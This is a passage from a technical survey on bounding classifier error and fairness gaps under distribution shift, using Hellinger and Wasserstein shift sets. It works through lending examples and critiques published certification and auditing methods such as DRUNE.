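In the regional example, half of the applicants lived in a city. If the city's share rises to 62.5% and nothing else changes, the overlap is 0.992 and the distance is 0.09. If the share rises to 77%, the distance is 0.2. The distance is also 0.2 if 7.8% of the target's applicants are of a kind that never occurred in the source and the rest are distributed as in the source, or if the target is the subpopulation that remains after dropping any 7.8% of the source.

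Every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source distribution is within Hellinger distance $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\alpha}}$ of it. For $\alpha=0.8$ this distance is 0.325, so a bound that holds up to 0.325 also holds for every subpopulation that makes up at least 80% of the source.

### A bound from three numbers

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the average loss of any model on any target within a distance $\rho$. They assume only that the loss lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The tester needs that maximum, the mean loss $m$ on the source and the standard deviation $s$ of the loss. With $c=1-\rho^2$, the smallest overlap that the distance allows, the bound is

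$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\; m+2c\sqrt{1-c^2}\;s+(1-c^2)\left(B-m-\frac{s^2}{B-m}\right).$$

The middle term grows with the spread of the loss, because a target can give more weight to cases with high losses. If every source case had the same loss, that term would vanish and only the last would remain. At distance 0.2, $1-c^2$ is 0.078, so the last term would then correspond to a target in which 7.8% of the people are newcomers with the maximum loss.

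The proof represents each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The overlap between two distributions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and average losses are also inner products of such vectors. The angles among three vectors constrain one another, so the angles known from the source limit the loss on the target. Weber and colleagues took the idea from quantum chemistry.

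For classification, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With a source error rate $e$, the bound becomes

$$e_Q\;\le\; e+2c\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}+(1-c^2)(1-2e).$$

The lending classifier has an error rate of 0.2. At distance 0.2, the three terms of the bound are 0.2, 0.215 and 0.047, which add up to a worst-case error rate of 0.462. This value is exact, because the tester can reach it by multiplying the weight of every misclassified applicant by 2.31 and that of every other applicant by 0.67. The overlap with the source is then 0.96, the minimum allowed. For losses that take more than two values, the bound may exceed the true worst case.

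The formula depends on the classifier only through $e$. The Hellinger distance is an f-divergence, so Hu and colleagues' objection to shift sets defined by f-divergences also applies here.

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that the bound holds only below a threshold distance and therefore only for small shifts. The threshold exists, but it costs a tester nothing. The bound can be rewritten as

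$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\; B-\frac{\left(c\,(B-m)-s\sqrt{1-c^2}\right)^2}{B-m},$$

and the threshold is the distance at which the bracket reaches zero, which is where the bound reaches $B$. Beyond that point the tester still knows that the loss can't exceed its maximum. For the lending classifier the threshold is 0.74, and at that distance some target really does have an error rate of 100%.

A more serious problem for a fairness test is that the bound grows quickly with distance. Counting approvals as losses makes it an upper bound on a group's acceptance rate, and Weber and colleagues give a matching lower bound. In the lending example, if each group's distribution may move by 0.2, an acceptance rate of 0.5 can become anything from 0.23 to 0.77, so the worst-case demographic parity gap is 0.54. With a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier passes only up to a distance of about 0.018.

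### Tests on images and text

Because the method treats the model as a black box, Weber and colleagues could apply it to much larger networks than earlier certificates allowed. They certified a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, as well as language models that judged Yelp reviews and pairs of sentences. All their bounds accounted for sampling error and held with 99% probability. *C-RAG* (2024) later used the same bound for language models that look up documents before they answer.

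To see how close the bounds came to real losses, the researchers generated 100,000 target distributions with different class shares from an image dataset and the Yelp reviews. They removed some classes, reduced others and added unseen ones. Every loss stayed within the certified limits, but with a clear gap. Random draws can miss the worst case, and the bound also covers many shifts unrelated to class shares.

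The bound was much tighter in an experiment with handwritten digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red. In the test data, the colours were swapped. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training data and failed on the test data. The researchers then mixed the two sets in varying proportions, which comes close to the worst case by design. If 10% of the digits in a target have swapped colours and all of those are misclassified, the error rate is 10%. For an error-free source, the formula also gives exactly 10% at the Hellinger distance between the source and that target.

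Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two earlier ones that use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into another. They computed the bounds for small, smooth networks on artificial data with two features, shifting every point by the same amount. Their bound was tighter and hardly changed as the networks grew, while the other two became looser. But the two distances define different sets of shifts, which both include the shifted data but otherwise overlap little, so the comparison doesn't show which method is tighter on the same set.

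### Splitting the population into cells

Some of the same researchers adapted the method to fairness in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022). They look for the highest average loss over all targets that lie within a distance $\rho$ of the source and have the same base rate in every group. They call such targets "fair" distributions. Their simpler version, sensitive shifting, assumes that repayers and defaulters within each group look the same as before, and that only their numbers change.

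1. Divide the evaluation data into cells by group and true label. The lending example has four: repayers and defaulters in group 1, and the same in group 2.
2. Record each cell's share of the source, $p$, and its average loss.
3. Describe the target by two numbers, the share $k$ of applicants who belong to group 2 and the share $r$ who would default. With equal base rates, each cell's share $q$ is a product of these, so group 2's defaulters make up $kr$ of the target.
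4. Turn the distance limit into a limit on the shares. Since the contents of the cells stay the same, the overlap is the sum of $\sqrt{pq}$ over the cells, and it must be at least $1-\rho^2$.
5. Find the $k$ and $r$ that give the highest average loss.

Suppose a different lending classifier has unequal error rates in four cells of equal size. At distance 0.2 the limit in step 4 is

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{k}+\sqrt{1-k}\right)\left(\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{1-r}\right)\ge 0.96,$$

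and the worst target has $k$ and $r$ both at about 0.70.

| Cell | Error rate | Share in the source | Share in the worst target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repayers | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Group 1, defaulters | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Group 2, repayers | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Group 2, defaulters | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

In the worst case, the overall error rate rises from 0.1375 to 0.192. Kang and colleagues also let the tester limit the difference between the groups' shares. If the groups must stay equal in size, only $r$ can change, and the worst case falls to 0.171. The original lending classifier has a 20% error rate in every cell, so changing the shares doesn't affect its overall error rate, and the certificate is 0.2 at any Hellinger distance.

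This version is tight, meaning that some target in the set has exactly the certified loss. Kang and colleagues also call the problem convex, which would guarantee that standard software finds the maximum. Their proof treats the average loss as linear in the unknowns, but the average loss contains the product of $k$ and $r$, so it can have several peaks. Software that stops at a lower peak would report too small a worst case. With two groups and two labels, the tester can avoid this by trying a fine grid of values for $k$ and $r$.

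### When the contents of the cells change too

In the other version, general shifting, the people within a cell may change as well. The distance limit becomes

$$\sum_{\text{cells}}\sqrt{pq}\,\left(1-h^2\right)\;\ge\;1-\rho^2,$$

where $h$ is the distance between a cell's old and new contents. Part of the allowed distance can go to changing the shares and the rest to changing the contents. Within each cell, Kang and colleagues apply the bound of Weber and colleagues, so the loss needs a known maximum and the tester also has to record its variance in every cell.

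The combined problem is hard to solve directly, so the researchers divide the possible values of $k$ and $r$ into small intervals. For each pair of intervals, they round the shares in whichever direction raises the bound, then solve the remaining convex problem. They keep the largest result. In their experiments, the intervals were 0.005 wide, which gives 40,000 pairs. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the size of the model.

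The worst case is much worse under general shifting than under sensitive shifting. In the four-cell example, the error rate on a target within a distance of 0.2 can reach 0.379 under general shifting, almost twice the 0.192 under sensitive shifting. For the original lending classifier, the figures are 0.462 and 0.2.

### Six datasets and 30,000 targets

Kang and colleagues tried both versions on six datasets that fairness researchers often use. The tasks were to predict income, reoffending, mortality, exam results, local crime rates and credit risk, and the groups were defined by sex, race or age. On each dataset they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. For each setting they generated 30,000 targets with equal base rates and compared the losses with the certificate.

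Under sensitive shifting, the highest losses came close to the certificate. For general shifting, the researchers generated targets by mixing in people with features absent from the source. The certificate was looser in this case but still low enough to be informative.

The clearest evidence on whether the certificate reflects fairness comes from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared their trained network with a hypothetical model that has the network's overall error rate, 0.148, in all four cells. The last row of the table applies Weber and colleagues' formula to this overall rate.

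| Bound on the error rate at distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive shifting, trained network | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
| Sensitive shifting, equal-error model | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| General shifting, trained network | 0.274 | 0.414 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.828 |
| General shifting, equal-error model | 0.266 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.824 |
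| Formula of Weber and colleagues, either model | 0.261 | 0.394 | 0.537 | 0.679 | 0.808 |

The two models differ clearly under sensitive shifting but barely under general shifting, where the difference at distance 0.2 is 0.007. One would expect this from the result of Hu and colleagues. If errors can gather anywhere within a cell, how they were initially spread across the cells hardly matters.

The last row is also lower than both rows for general shifting, even though it covers more targets, including those with unequal base rates. A tester who wants to bound the error rate under general shifting would have gotten a tighter bound here without the cells. Kang and colleagues attribute the looseness to the bound they use within each cell. But that bound is exact for error rates, so the rounding on the grid, perhaps with an allowance for sampling error, is a more likely cause.

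They also compared their bound for general shifting with one of the Wasserstein bounds, again on artificial data with two features, and found theirs much tighter. This was partly because their bound covered only distributions with equal base rates, a restriction the Wasserstein bound did not impose.

### A bound on loss, not on unfairness

Both versions certify an average loss. Kang and colleagues connect this loss to fairness with a short proof. If the error rate in every cell of the target is at most $\varepsilon$, all true positive rates lie between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1, and all false positive rates between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Neither rate can differ between groups by more than $\varepsilon$. If the groups have equal base rates, their acceptance rates also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because each group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates,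 and the weights are the same for every group.

The condition must hold in every cell, which an overall average doesn't guarantee. The classifier in the four-cell example has a certificate of 0.192 for sensitive shifting at distance 0.2, but this doesn't limit its equalized odds gap. The gap is 0.20 on every target in the set because the classifier approves 10% of defaulters in group 1 and 30% in group 2.

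The certificate can rank classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier that approves every repayer and 27.5% of defaulters in both groups also has an overall error rate of 0.1375 on the source. Its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are zero on every target with equal base rates, but its certificate is 0.211, worse than the 0.192 of the classifier with the gap of 0.20. The certificate rises whenever errors are uneven across cells, even when, as here, they differ only between repayers and defaulters and not between groups. This problem could not appear in the Adult comparison because its "fair" model had equal error rates across labels as well as groups.

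A tester can calculate the gaps directly from the cells. Under sensitive shifting, the true and false positive rates stay the same, so the equalized odds gap in the four-cell example remains 0.20. The acceptance rates on the source are 52.5% and 60%, a gap of 0.075. If the share of defaulters rises to 77% in both groups, the highest value possible at distance 0.2, the acceptance-rate gap grows to 0.142.

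If the distribution within each cell may also shift by a Hellinger distance of up to 0.2, the formula of Weber and colleagues applies to each rate separately. For the original lending classifier, the true positive rate could lie between 0.54 and 0.97, so the equal opportunity gap could be as large as 0.43.

### The case for equal base rates, and against it

Kang and colleagues give several reasons for restricting the targets to equal base rates. Real data often carry bias from how they were collected, and a model that has learned this bias should do badly on a population without it. With equal base rates, a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, so the certificate compares a model with an attainable ideal. If repayers look alike in all groups, and defaulters do too, then the groups differ only in their base rates, and equalising these removes the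 difference.

These are good reasons for a benchmark to compare models on an ideal population. But a deployer needs to know about the population the classifier will meet, and there is no reason to expect its base rates to be equal. The certificate excludes every target with unequal base rates, such as the population after a factory that mostly employed group 2 closes. The closure lowers that group's base rate, which also makes the groups' acceptance rates diverge.

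When the base rates differ in the source, the shift set doesn't contain the source, so the certificate doesn't cover an unchanged population. At short distances the set may be empty. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the nearest distribution with equal base rates lies at a distance of 0.073, and no certificate exists below that. Whether the set is empty depends only on the groups' shares and base rates, so the result would be the same for a classifier that never made a mistake, although Kang and colleagues suggest that the model is probably unfair when the set is empty.

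For sensitive shifting, the tester can drop the restriction and let the four cell shares vary freely within the distance limit. The source distribution always satisfies this limit. The average loss is then linear in the shares, so the problem becomes convex and standard software can solve it reliably. In the four-cell example, dropping the restriction raises the worst-case error rate at distance 0.2 only from 0.192 to 0.197.

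## Moving cases across the decision boundary with the Wasserstein distance

A limit on the Hellinger distance allows new kinds of applicants, but it doesn't account for how much they differ from the old ones. Suppose everybody in the evaluation data earns a few dollars more next year, and none of the new incomes matches an old one. The two sets of applicants have no case in common, so the Hellinger distance between them is 1, the maximum, although a lender would hardly notice the change. Reweighting the evaluation data can't produce the new applicants. The Wasserstein distance measures how far people's features have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is a few dollars.

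A transport plan $\pi$ states how much probability moves from each case $z$ under $P$ to each case $z'$ under $Q$, and a cost $c(z,z')$ gives the length of each move. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_q(P,Q)=\left(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(z,z')^q\big]\right)^{1/q}.$$

The exponent $q$ determines how heavily long moves count. If the optimal transport plan moves a tenth of the applicants by one unit and leaves the rest in place, the distance is 0.1 for $q=1$ and 0.32 for $q=2$. For $q=\infty$ it is 1, the length of the longest move.

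The shift set now consists of every target within a distance $\delta$ of the source. To find the highest average of some quantity $f$ over this set, the tester can use a duality theorem:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_q(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[f(Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\delta^q+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{z'}\big(f(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')^q\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ penalizes movement. For a given $\lambda$, each case moves to the point where $f$ minus the penalty for moving there is highest. As with reweighting, the tester searches over one number instead of all distributions. Any $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case.

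### Bounds on equal opportunity

In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) mainly studied how to train a fair logistic regression. They also showed how to calculate the highest and lowest equal opportunity gap a trained classifier could have on distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the test data, using $q=1$. They worried that a regulator's verdict on a classifier might depend on which test data happened to be available.

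Taskesen and colleagues require every target to have the same proportions of repayers and defaulters in each group as the test data. With these proportions fixed, they can find the worst case in each direction with one linear program, and they don't need a grid like the one Mandal and colleagues use. The larger of the two results is the worst-case gap.

Their transport cost is the sum of the distance between the old and new features, a penalty for changing a person's group and a penalty for changing the label. They interpret the two penalties as the tester's trust in the group and label records. A tester who suspects that some repayments were recorded wrongly can set a low penalty for labels, and the linear program will then relabel some cases if that widens the gap. If both penalties are infinite, only features can change, and the program reduces to a simpler problem. The tester can move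 cases only by a limited amount and must choose which applicants to push across the decision boundary, the line in feature space that separates refusals from approvals.

Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, limited how far each individual case may move, which corresponds to $q=\infty$. They considered linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if the score $w^\top x+b$ is at least zero. A move of length $\delta$ changes this score by at most $\delta\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the length of $w$ if the tester measures distance in a straight line. Leaving aside a small safety margin that they add for training, the worst-case gap in favour of group 1 is

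$$P\big(w^\top X+b\ge-\delta\|w\|_*\mid A=1,Y=1\big)-P\big(w^\top X+b\ge\delta\|w\|_*\mid A=2,Y=1\big).$$

The first term counts the repayers in group 1 who are approved or could be after a move of at most $\delta$. The second counts the repayers in group 2 who stay approved after every such move. To train a classifier under this limit, Wang and colleagues needed an optimisation program with several yes-or-no variables per case, but a tester with a finished classifier only has to count. The same approach gives the worst-case error rate, by counting every correct decision within $\delta$ of the boundary as an error.

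### The 2025 audit

Ehyaei and colleagues extended these ideas to other fairness criteria and to any $q\geq1$. Their definition compares the approval rates in two sets of people, $S_1$ and $S_2$. For demographic parity these are the two groups, and for equal opportunity they are the groups' repayers. With $\hat P$ for the distribution of the evaluation data, a classifier meets the definition if

$$\max_{Q:\,W_q(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\big|\,P_Q(\hat Y=1\mid S_1)-P_Q(\hat Y=1\mid S_2)\,\big|\le\tau.$$

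For equalized odds, the condition must hold for repayers and for defaulters.

The audit assumes that labels and group membership never change. Formally, such a change has infinite cost, so every target in the shift set has the same proportion $p_{ay}$ of people with group $a$ and label $y$ as the evaluation data. Only the features within these cells move, and the cells share one budget:

$$\sum_{a,y}p_{ay}\,W_q(\hat P_{ay},Q_{ay})^q\le\delta^q,$$

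where $\hat P_{ay}$ and $Q_{ay}$ are the distributions of the features within a cell before and after the shift.

This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. Demographic parity doesn't involve labels, so its worst case stays the same even if labels change, provided the features in each group move no further than the budget allows. A group's true positive rate depends only on the features of its repayers. If a recession turns low-income repayers into defaulters, the remaining repayers have higher incomes on average, which the tester can treat as a movement of repayers' features. The audit covers the recession if that movement fits within the budget. With $q=\infty$ the movement rarely fits, because replacing even a few low-income repayers with high-income ones requires long moves.

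Overall error rates depend on how common each cell is. Wang and colleagues warn that fixing the cell proportions invalidates finite-sample guarantees unless the true proportions equal those in the sample, and they almost never match exactly. The 2025 audit also fixes the proportions. A mismatch is acceptable for its fairness gaps, which compare rates within cells, but a tester who checks worst-case accuracy over the same set needs to account for it.

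For $q=\infty$, Ehyaei and colleagues derive a closed form. If $D$ is an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, the difference between the approval rates in $S_1$ and $S_2$ can grow by

$$P(\text{refused},\,D<\delta\mid S_1)+P(\text{approved},\,D<\delta\mid S_2).$$

This agrees with the count from Wang and colleagues for a linear classifier and equal opportunity, but it also holds for curved boundaries. The tester then swaps $S_1$ and $S_2$ to find the worst case in the other direction.

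Unlike the bounds from unrestricted reweighting or the Hellinger distance, this result depends on how many applicants are near the decision boundary as well as on the approval rates. Two classifiers with identical approval rates can therefore get different results if one has more applicants near its boundary.

### A knapsack with ten applicants

For finite $q$ the budget limits the total movement, and the tester has to decide how to spend it. A refused applicant in $S_1$ who crosses the boundary raises that set's approval rate, and an approved applicant in $S_2$ who crosses lowers the other rate. Nobody else needs to move. If $\xi_i$ is the fraction of case $i$ that crosses, the largest growth in the gap is

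$$\max_{0\le\xi_i\le1}\ \frac1n\sum_i\omega_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i d_i^{\,q}\,\xi_i\le\delta^q,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $d_i$ is the distance of case $i$ from the boundary, and $\omega_i$ is 1 divided by the proportion of all cases that belong to its set. Mathematicians call this a continuous knapsack problem, after a thief who fills a bag with the most valuable goods per kilogram and may cut the last item. The solution is equally simple: sort the cases by $\omega_i/d_i^{\,q}$ and move them in that order until the budget runs out. Taskesen and colleagues had already published this solution for equal opportunity with $q=1$. Ehyaei and colleagues combine it with a numerical method for finding the distances and call the resulting algorithm DRUNE, for Distributionally Robust Unfairness Estimator.

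In a small example, we test a classifier for demographic parity on ten applicants, five from each group, with $q=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The classifier refuses two people in group 1, at distances 0.1 and 0.4 from the boundary, and approves two in group 2, at distances 0.2 and 0.5. The approval rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The total budget is $10\times0.05=0.5$, and each full crossing changes one group's approval rate by 0.2.

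| Applicant | Distance | Fraction moved | Budget spent | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, refused | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Group 2, approved | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group 1, refused | 0.4 | ½ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group 2, approved | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The budget is enough for two and a half crossings, which increase the gap by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7. In the half crossing, half of one applicant's probability moves to a point across the boundary and the other half stays. In the opposite direction, the gap starts at −0.2, so reaching 0.7 would take four and a half crossings.

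The duality theorem confirms the result. With the multiplier $\lambda=5$, moving the first applicant across the boundary gives a net gain of $2-5\times0.1=1.5$, and moving the second gives 1. The net gain is zero for the third and negative for the fourth. The bound on the growth is therefore $5\times0.05+(1.5+1)/10=0.5$. Using $\lambda=4$ would give 0.52, which is a valid bound but slightly too high.

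The choice of $q$ matters as much as the choice of $\delta$. With $q=2$ and the same $\delta$, the budget allows only 1.375 crossings and the gap grows by 0.275. With $q=\infty$ the gap doesn't grow, because nobody is within 0.05 of the boundary.

The difference can be far greater in a larger population. Suppose the lending classifier's decision depends on a single feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. It approves the upper half of each group, so the boundary is at the mean, where applicants are most common. With a tolerance of 0.05 for demographic parity, the classifier passes at $q=\infty$ as long as nobody moves by more than about 0.063. At $q=1$ it passes only if the average movement is at most 0.0008, because the worst-case target leaves almost everybody in place and uses all the allowed movement on applicants next to the boundary.

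Ehyaei and colleagues prove that when there are applicants right up to the boundary, the added gap grows at least roughly in proportion to $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$ for small shifts. At $q=1$ this is the square root of $\delta$, so cutting the shift size to a quarter only halves the added gap. If there are no applicants within some margin of the boundary, the added gap is at most proportional to $\delta^q$, which shrinks much faster as $\delta$ decreases.

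### Why small groups are the most exposed

Moving one person a given distance adds the same amount to the Wasserstein distance in either group, but it can change the approval rate of the smaller group more. If group 1 has 900 applicants and group 2 has 100, one person crossing the boundary changes group 1's approval rate by 0.11 percentage points and group 2's by 1 point. At $q=1$, it is therefore worth moving members of group 2 from up to nine times as far from the boundary as members of group 1.

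In the bell-curve example, an average movement of 0.0008 added 0.05 to the gap when the groups were equal in size. With a 90 to 10 split, the same average movement adds about 0.083, with 0.075 coming from group 2. For equal opportunity, the relevant group size is the number of people who would repay. If half of group 2 would repay, only 50 people determine its true positive rate, and each one who crosses the boundary changes the rate by two percentage points.

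The effect depends on the shared budget. At $q=\infty$ each person has a separate limit, and the closed form depends only on the share of each group near the boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues offer a simpler condition here, which divides the share of the whole population near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population. They conclude from it that a small minority makes the standard much harder to meet, but the condition can overstate the gap because it allows for the possibility that everyone near the boundary belongs to the minority. In the bell-curve example with a 10% minority and $\delta=0.063$, it gives a worst-case gap of 0.5, while the exact formula gives 0.05. The exact formula is the better choice for a tester who already has the distances.

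### Experiments on eight datasets

To measure sampling variation, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 cases from each of eight datasets, which cover income, bank marketing, health care, credit, bar exams and photographs of celebrities. They rechecked a fixed classifier and also trained a new one on every sample. The gaps varied widely with the new classifiers too, for example on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

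They then used HELOC to test the worst-case estimate. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 cases, trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and calculated the gap between older and younger applicants in the sample. They also ran DRUNE with $q=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, and compared both results with the gap on the full dataset, which they treated as the true value. The worst-case estimate was usually larger than the full-dataset gap. The appendix instead lists $\delta=0.001$ and 1,000 runs, so it is unclear how large a shift the estimate allowed for.

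The full dataset comes from the same population as the samples, so the comparison tests sampling error and not a real shift. The test is also easy to pass. In the bell-curve example, setting $q=2$ and $\delta=0.01$ adds 0.07 to the gap, more than twice the standard error of about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000. An auditor who added 0.07 to every measured gap would also have exceeded the true value in nearly every run. A stronger test would compare the estimate with the gap at another lender or in a later year, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did for accuracy with a second hospital. The researchers also drew equal numbers from both groups, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimate works when one group is a small minority.

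### What the sampling theorems cover

The tester can only calculate the worst case around the evaluation data, but a certificate has to cover targets around the source. Ehyaei and colleagues present two results that relate the two. Their Theorem 4 states that, with a large enough sample and with high probability, the worst-case gap within $\delta$ of the sample is at least as large as the gap on the source. They introduce the theorem as a guarantee under distribution shift, but it covers only the source population, because all of $\delta$ is used to allow for sampling error and none is left for a change in the population. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap would also give an upper bound on the source gap.

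The theorem also requires an enormous sample. Its conditions imply that $n$ must exceed $(96L/\delta^2)^2$, where $L$ is a constant that increases with the number of parameters in the model. Even if $L$ were 1, a $\delta$ of 0.01 would require more than 900 billion cases. The requirement is this large partly because the theorem holds for every classifier in a family at once, which is useful for training but unnecessary for testing a single finished classifier.

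Proposition 5 concerns every target within a given distance of the source, but its bound runs in the wrong direction for a certificate. It states that the worst case within $\delta$ of the sample is no larger than the worst case within a slightly larger distance of the source, so a developer can be assured that the test isn't much too strict. A certificate needs the reverse, that the worst case around the source is no larger than the one the tester calculated. Ehyaei and colleagues describe the two statements as equivalent, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

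The tester could obtain the missing guarantee by showing that the sample lies within some distance $r$ of the source. Every target within $\delta$ of the source is then within $\delta+r$ of the sample, so the tester can run the audit with the larger radius. The appendix to the 2025 paper gives a bound on $r$, but with many features it shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With ten features and 10,000 cases, the bound is $10{,}000^{-1/10}$, or about 0.4, times an unknown constant. Adding 0.4 to a $\delta$ of 0.01 would make almost any classifier fail the audit.

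A tester can avoid this problem for a finished classifier with known distances. At $q=\infty$, the worst-case gap is the share of group 1 that is approved or within $\delta$ of approval, minus the share of group 2 that is approved and more than $\delta$ from refusal. Both shares are ordinary proportions, so the usual standard error applies, however many features there are. In the bell-curve example with 500 applicants per group, the worst-case gap at $\delta=0.063$ is 0.05, and adding two standard errors gives about 0.11. This bound covers every target within $\delta$ of the source, at an approximate confidence level.

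For finite $q$, the tester can choose $\lambda$ on one half of the data and calculate the average in the duality theorem on the other half. Since any $\lambda$ gives a valid bound and the averaged values have a known maximum, a standard confidence limit for an average is enough. The tester has to either treat the groups' shares of the source as known or add a small allowance for error in estimating them.

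### Finding the distances

Barrainkua and colleagues asked for a model-agnostic test. The knapsack step is model-agnostic because it needs only each applicant's group, label, decision and distance from the boundary, but the distances can be hard to calculate. For a linear classifier, the distance is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_*$, which the tester can calculate from the weights. For other models, DRUNE starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it with Newton's method, which uses the first and second derivatives of the score. The computation for each applicant grows with the cube of the number of features.

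Ehyaei and colleagues applied DRUNE to logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. They included two tree-based methods, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, only in the experiments on sampling variation. Newton's method can't use the scores from these methods because they change in jumps. A tester who has access to a single decision tree's thresholds could calculate the distances exactly, but this is much harder when hundreds of trees are combined.

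A second version of DRUNE replaces Newton's method with a grid over the feature space. A tester could build such a grid with queries alone, by asking for the decision at every point. But with ten features and 20 values for each, the grid has about 10 trillion points.

Approximate distances can also weaken a certificate. If a tester changes a refused application step by step until the classifier approves it, the total change shows that the boundary is at most that far away. The search may have missed a closer point, and Newton's method can also settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest. Taskesen and colleagues acknowledge that complicated models such as neural networks may require heuristics for this step. Overestimated distances make crossings seem to require more change than they do, so the calculated gap is too small. The result can justify rejecting a classifier but not approving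 one. Approval requires proof that the boundary is at least a certain distance away, which a limited number of queries can't provide without further knowledge of the model.

### The effect of feature scales

Even exact distances depend on the units of the features. Suppose the distances in the ten-applicant example are differences in income, measured in units of $10,000. If the tester records income in units of $1,000 instead, every distance becomes ten times as large. With the same $\delta$ of 0.05, the budget now covers only half a crossing, and the gap grows by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

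With a single feature, the tester can correct for a change of units by changing $\delta$ in proportion. With several features, the relative scales also determine which applicants cross the boundary first. Suppose one refused applicant needs another $1,000 of income and a second needs another year in the same job. They are equally close to the boundary if a unit means $1,000 or one year, but the first is ten times as far away if a unit of income is $100. When the two groups tend to fall short on different features, a developer who is free to choose the scales can make the worst-case gap look smaller. A common convention is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, but this treats a typical difference in income as equal to a typical difference in job tenure, regardless of which is more likely to change.

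Categories such as renting or owning a home have no natural distance between them. If the data record them as 0 and 1, the nearest point on the boundary may describe an applicant with a value of 0.4, which corresponds to neither category. The worst case over a set that includes such applicants is still a valid upper bound, but a classifier may fail the test because of applicants who can't exist.

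## Limiting the test to named kinds of change

The shift sets described so far limit the size of a change but hardly restrict its kind, so the worst case is often a population that no ordinary cause would produce. A tester who knows something about the likely cause can narrow the set. If a lender expects a factory closure to lower one group's base rate, it can test the classifier against lower base rates for that group and hold everything else fixed. The worst-case gap is then smaller, but the result holds only if nothing else changes.

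### When base rates change

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies populations in which each group's base rate can change by a different amount, while the features of repayers and of defaulters within each group stay the same. In one example, a disease becomes more common in one group because of that group's environment, but its symptoms don't change.

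The classifier decides from the features, so it approves the same proportion of a group's repayers as before, and the same proportion of its defaulters. The true and false positive rates therefore stay fixed, and so does the equalized odds gap, however far the base rates move. Acceptance rates do change. A group's approved applicants consist of approved repayers and approved defaulters, so with base rate $b$, true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$,

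$$P(\hat Y=1)=b\,t+(1-b)\,f=f+b\,(t-f).$$

In the lending example, both groups start with a base rate of 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 0.5. If group 2's base rate falls to 0.3, its acceptance rate becomes

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38.$$

The demographic parity gap rises from zero to 0.12, while equalized odds still holds. The classifier is still right in 80% of cases in each group, but the share of approved applicants in group 2 who default rises from 20% to 37%.

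Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can't generally keep demographic parity when base rates change. Suppose the acceptance rates are equal with base rates $b_1$ and $b_2$, and also with base rates $b_1'$ and $b_2'$. Then

$$f_1+b_1(t_1-f_1)=f_2+b_2(t_2-f_2),$$

$$f_1+b_1'(t_1-f_1)=f_2+b_2'(t_2-f_2).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$(b_1'-b_1)(t_1-f_1)=(b_2'-b_2)(t_2-f_2).$$

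Each side is the change in one group's acceptance rate. If $t=f$ in both groups, the two sides are always equal, but the classifier is useless for lending because it approves repayers and defaulters equally often. Otherwise the base rates have to change in a particular ratio. In the lending example, $t-f$ is 0.6 in both groups, so both base rates must rise or fall by the same number of percentage points. The theorem omits the case where $t=f$ in only one group, in which that group's base rate can change freely as long as the other group's does not change.

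The paper also remarks that demographic parity still holds if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this isn't true in general. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2, and a classifier approves 80% of repayers in both groups, 20% of group 1's defaulters and 40% of group 2's, both acceptance rates are 0.5. If both base rates fall by two fifths, to 0.3 and 0.15, the acceptance rates become 0.38 and 0.46.

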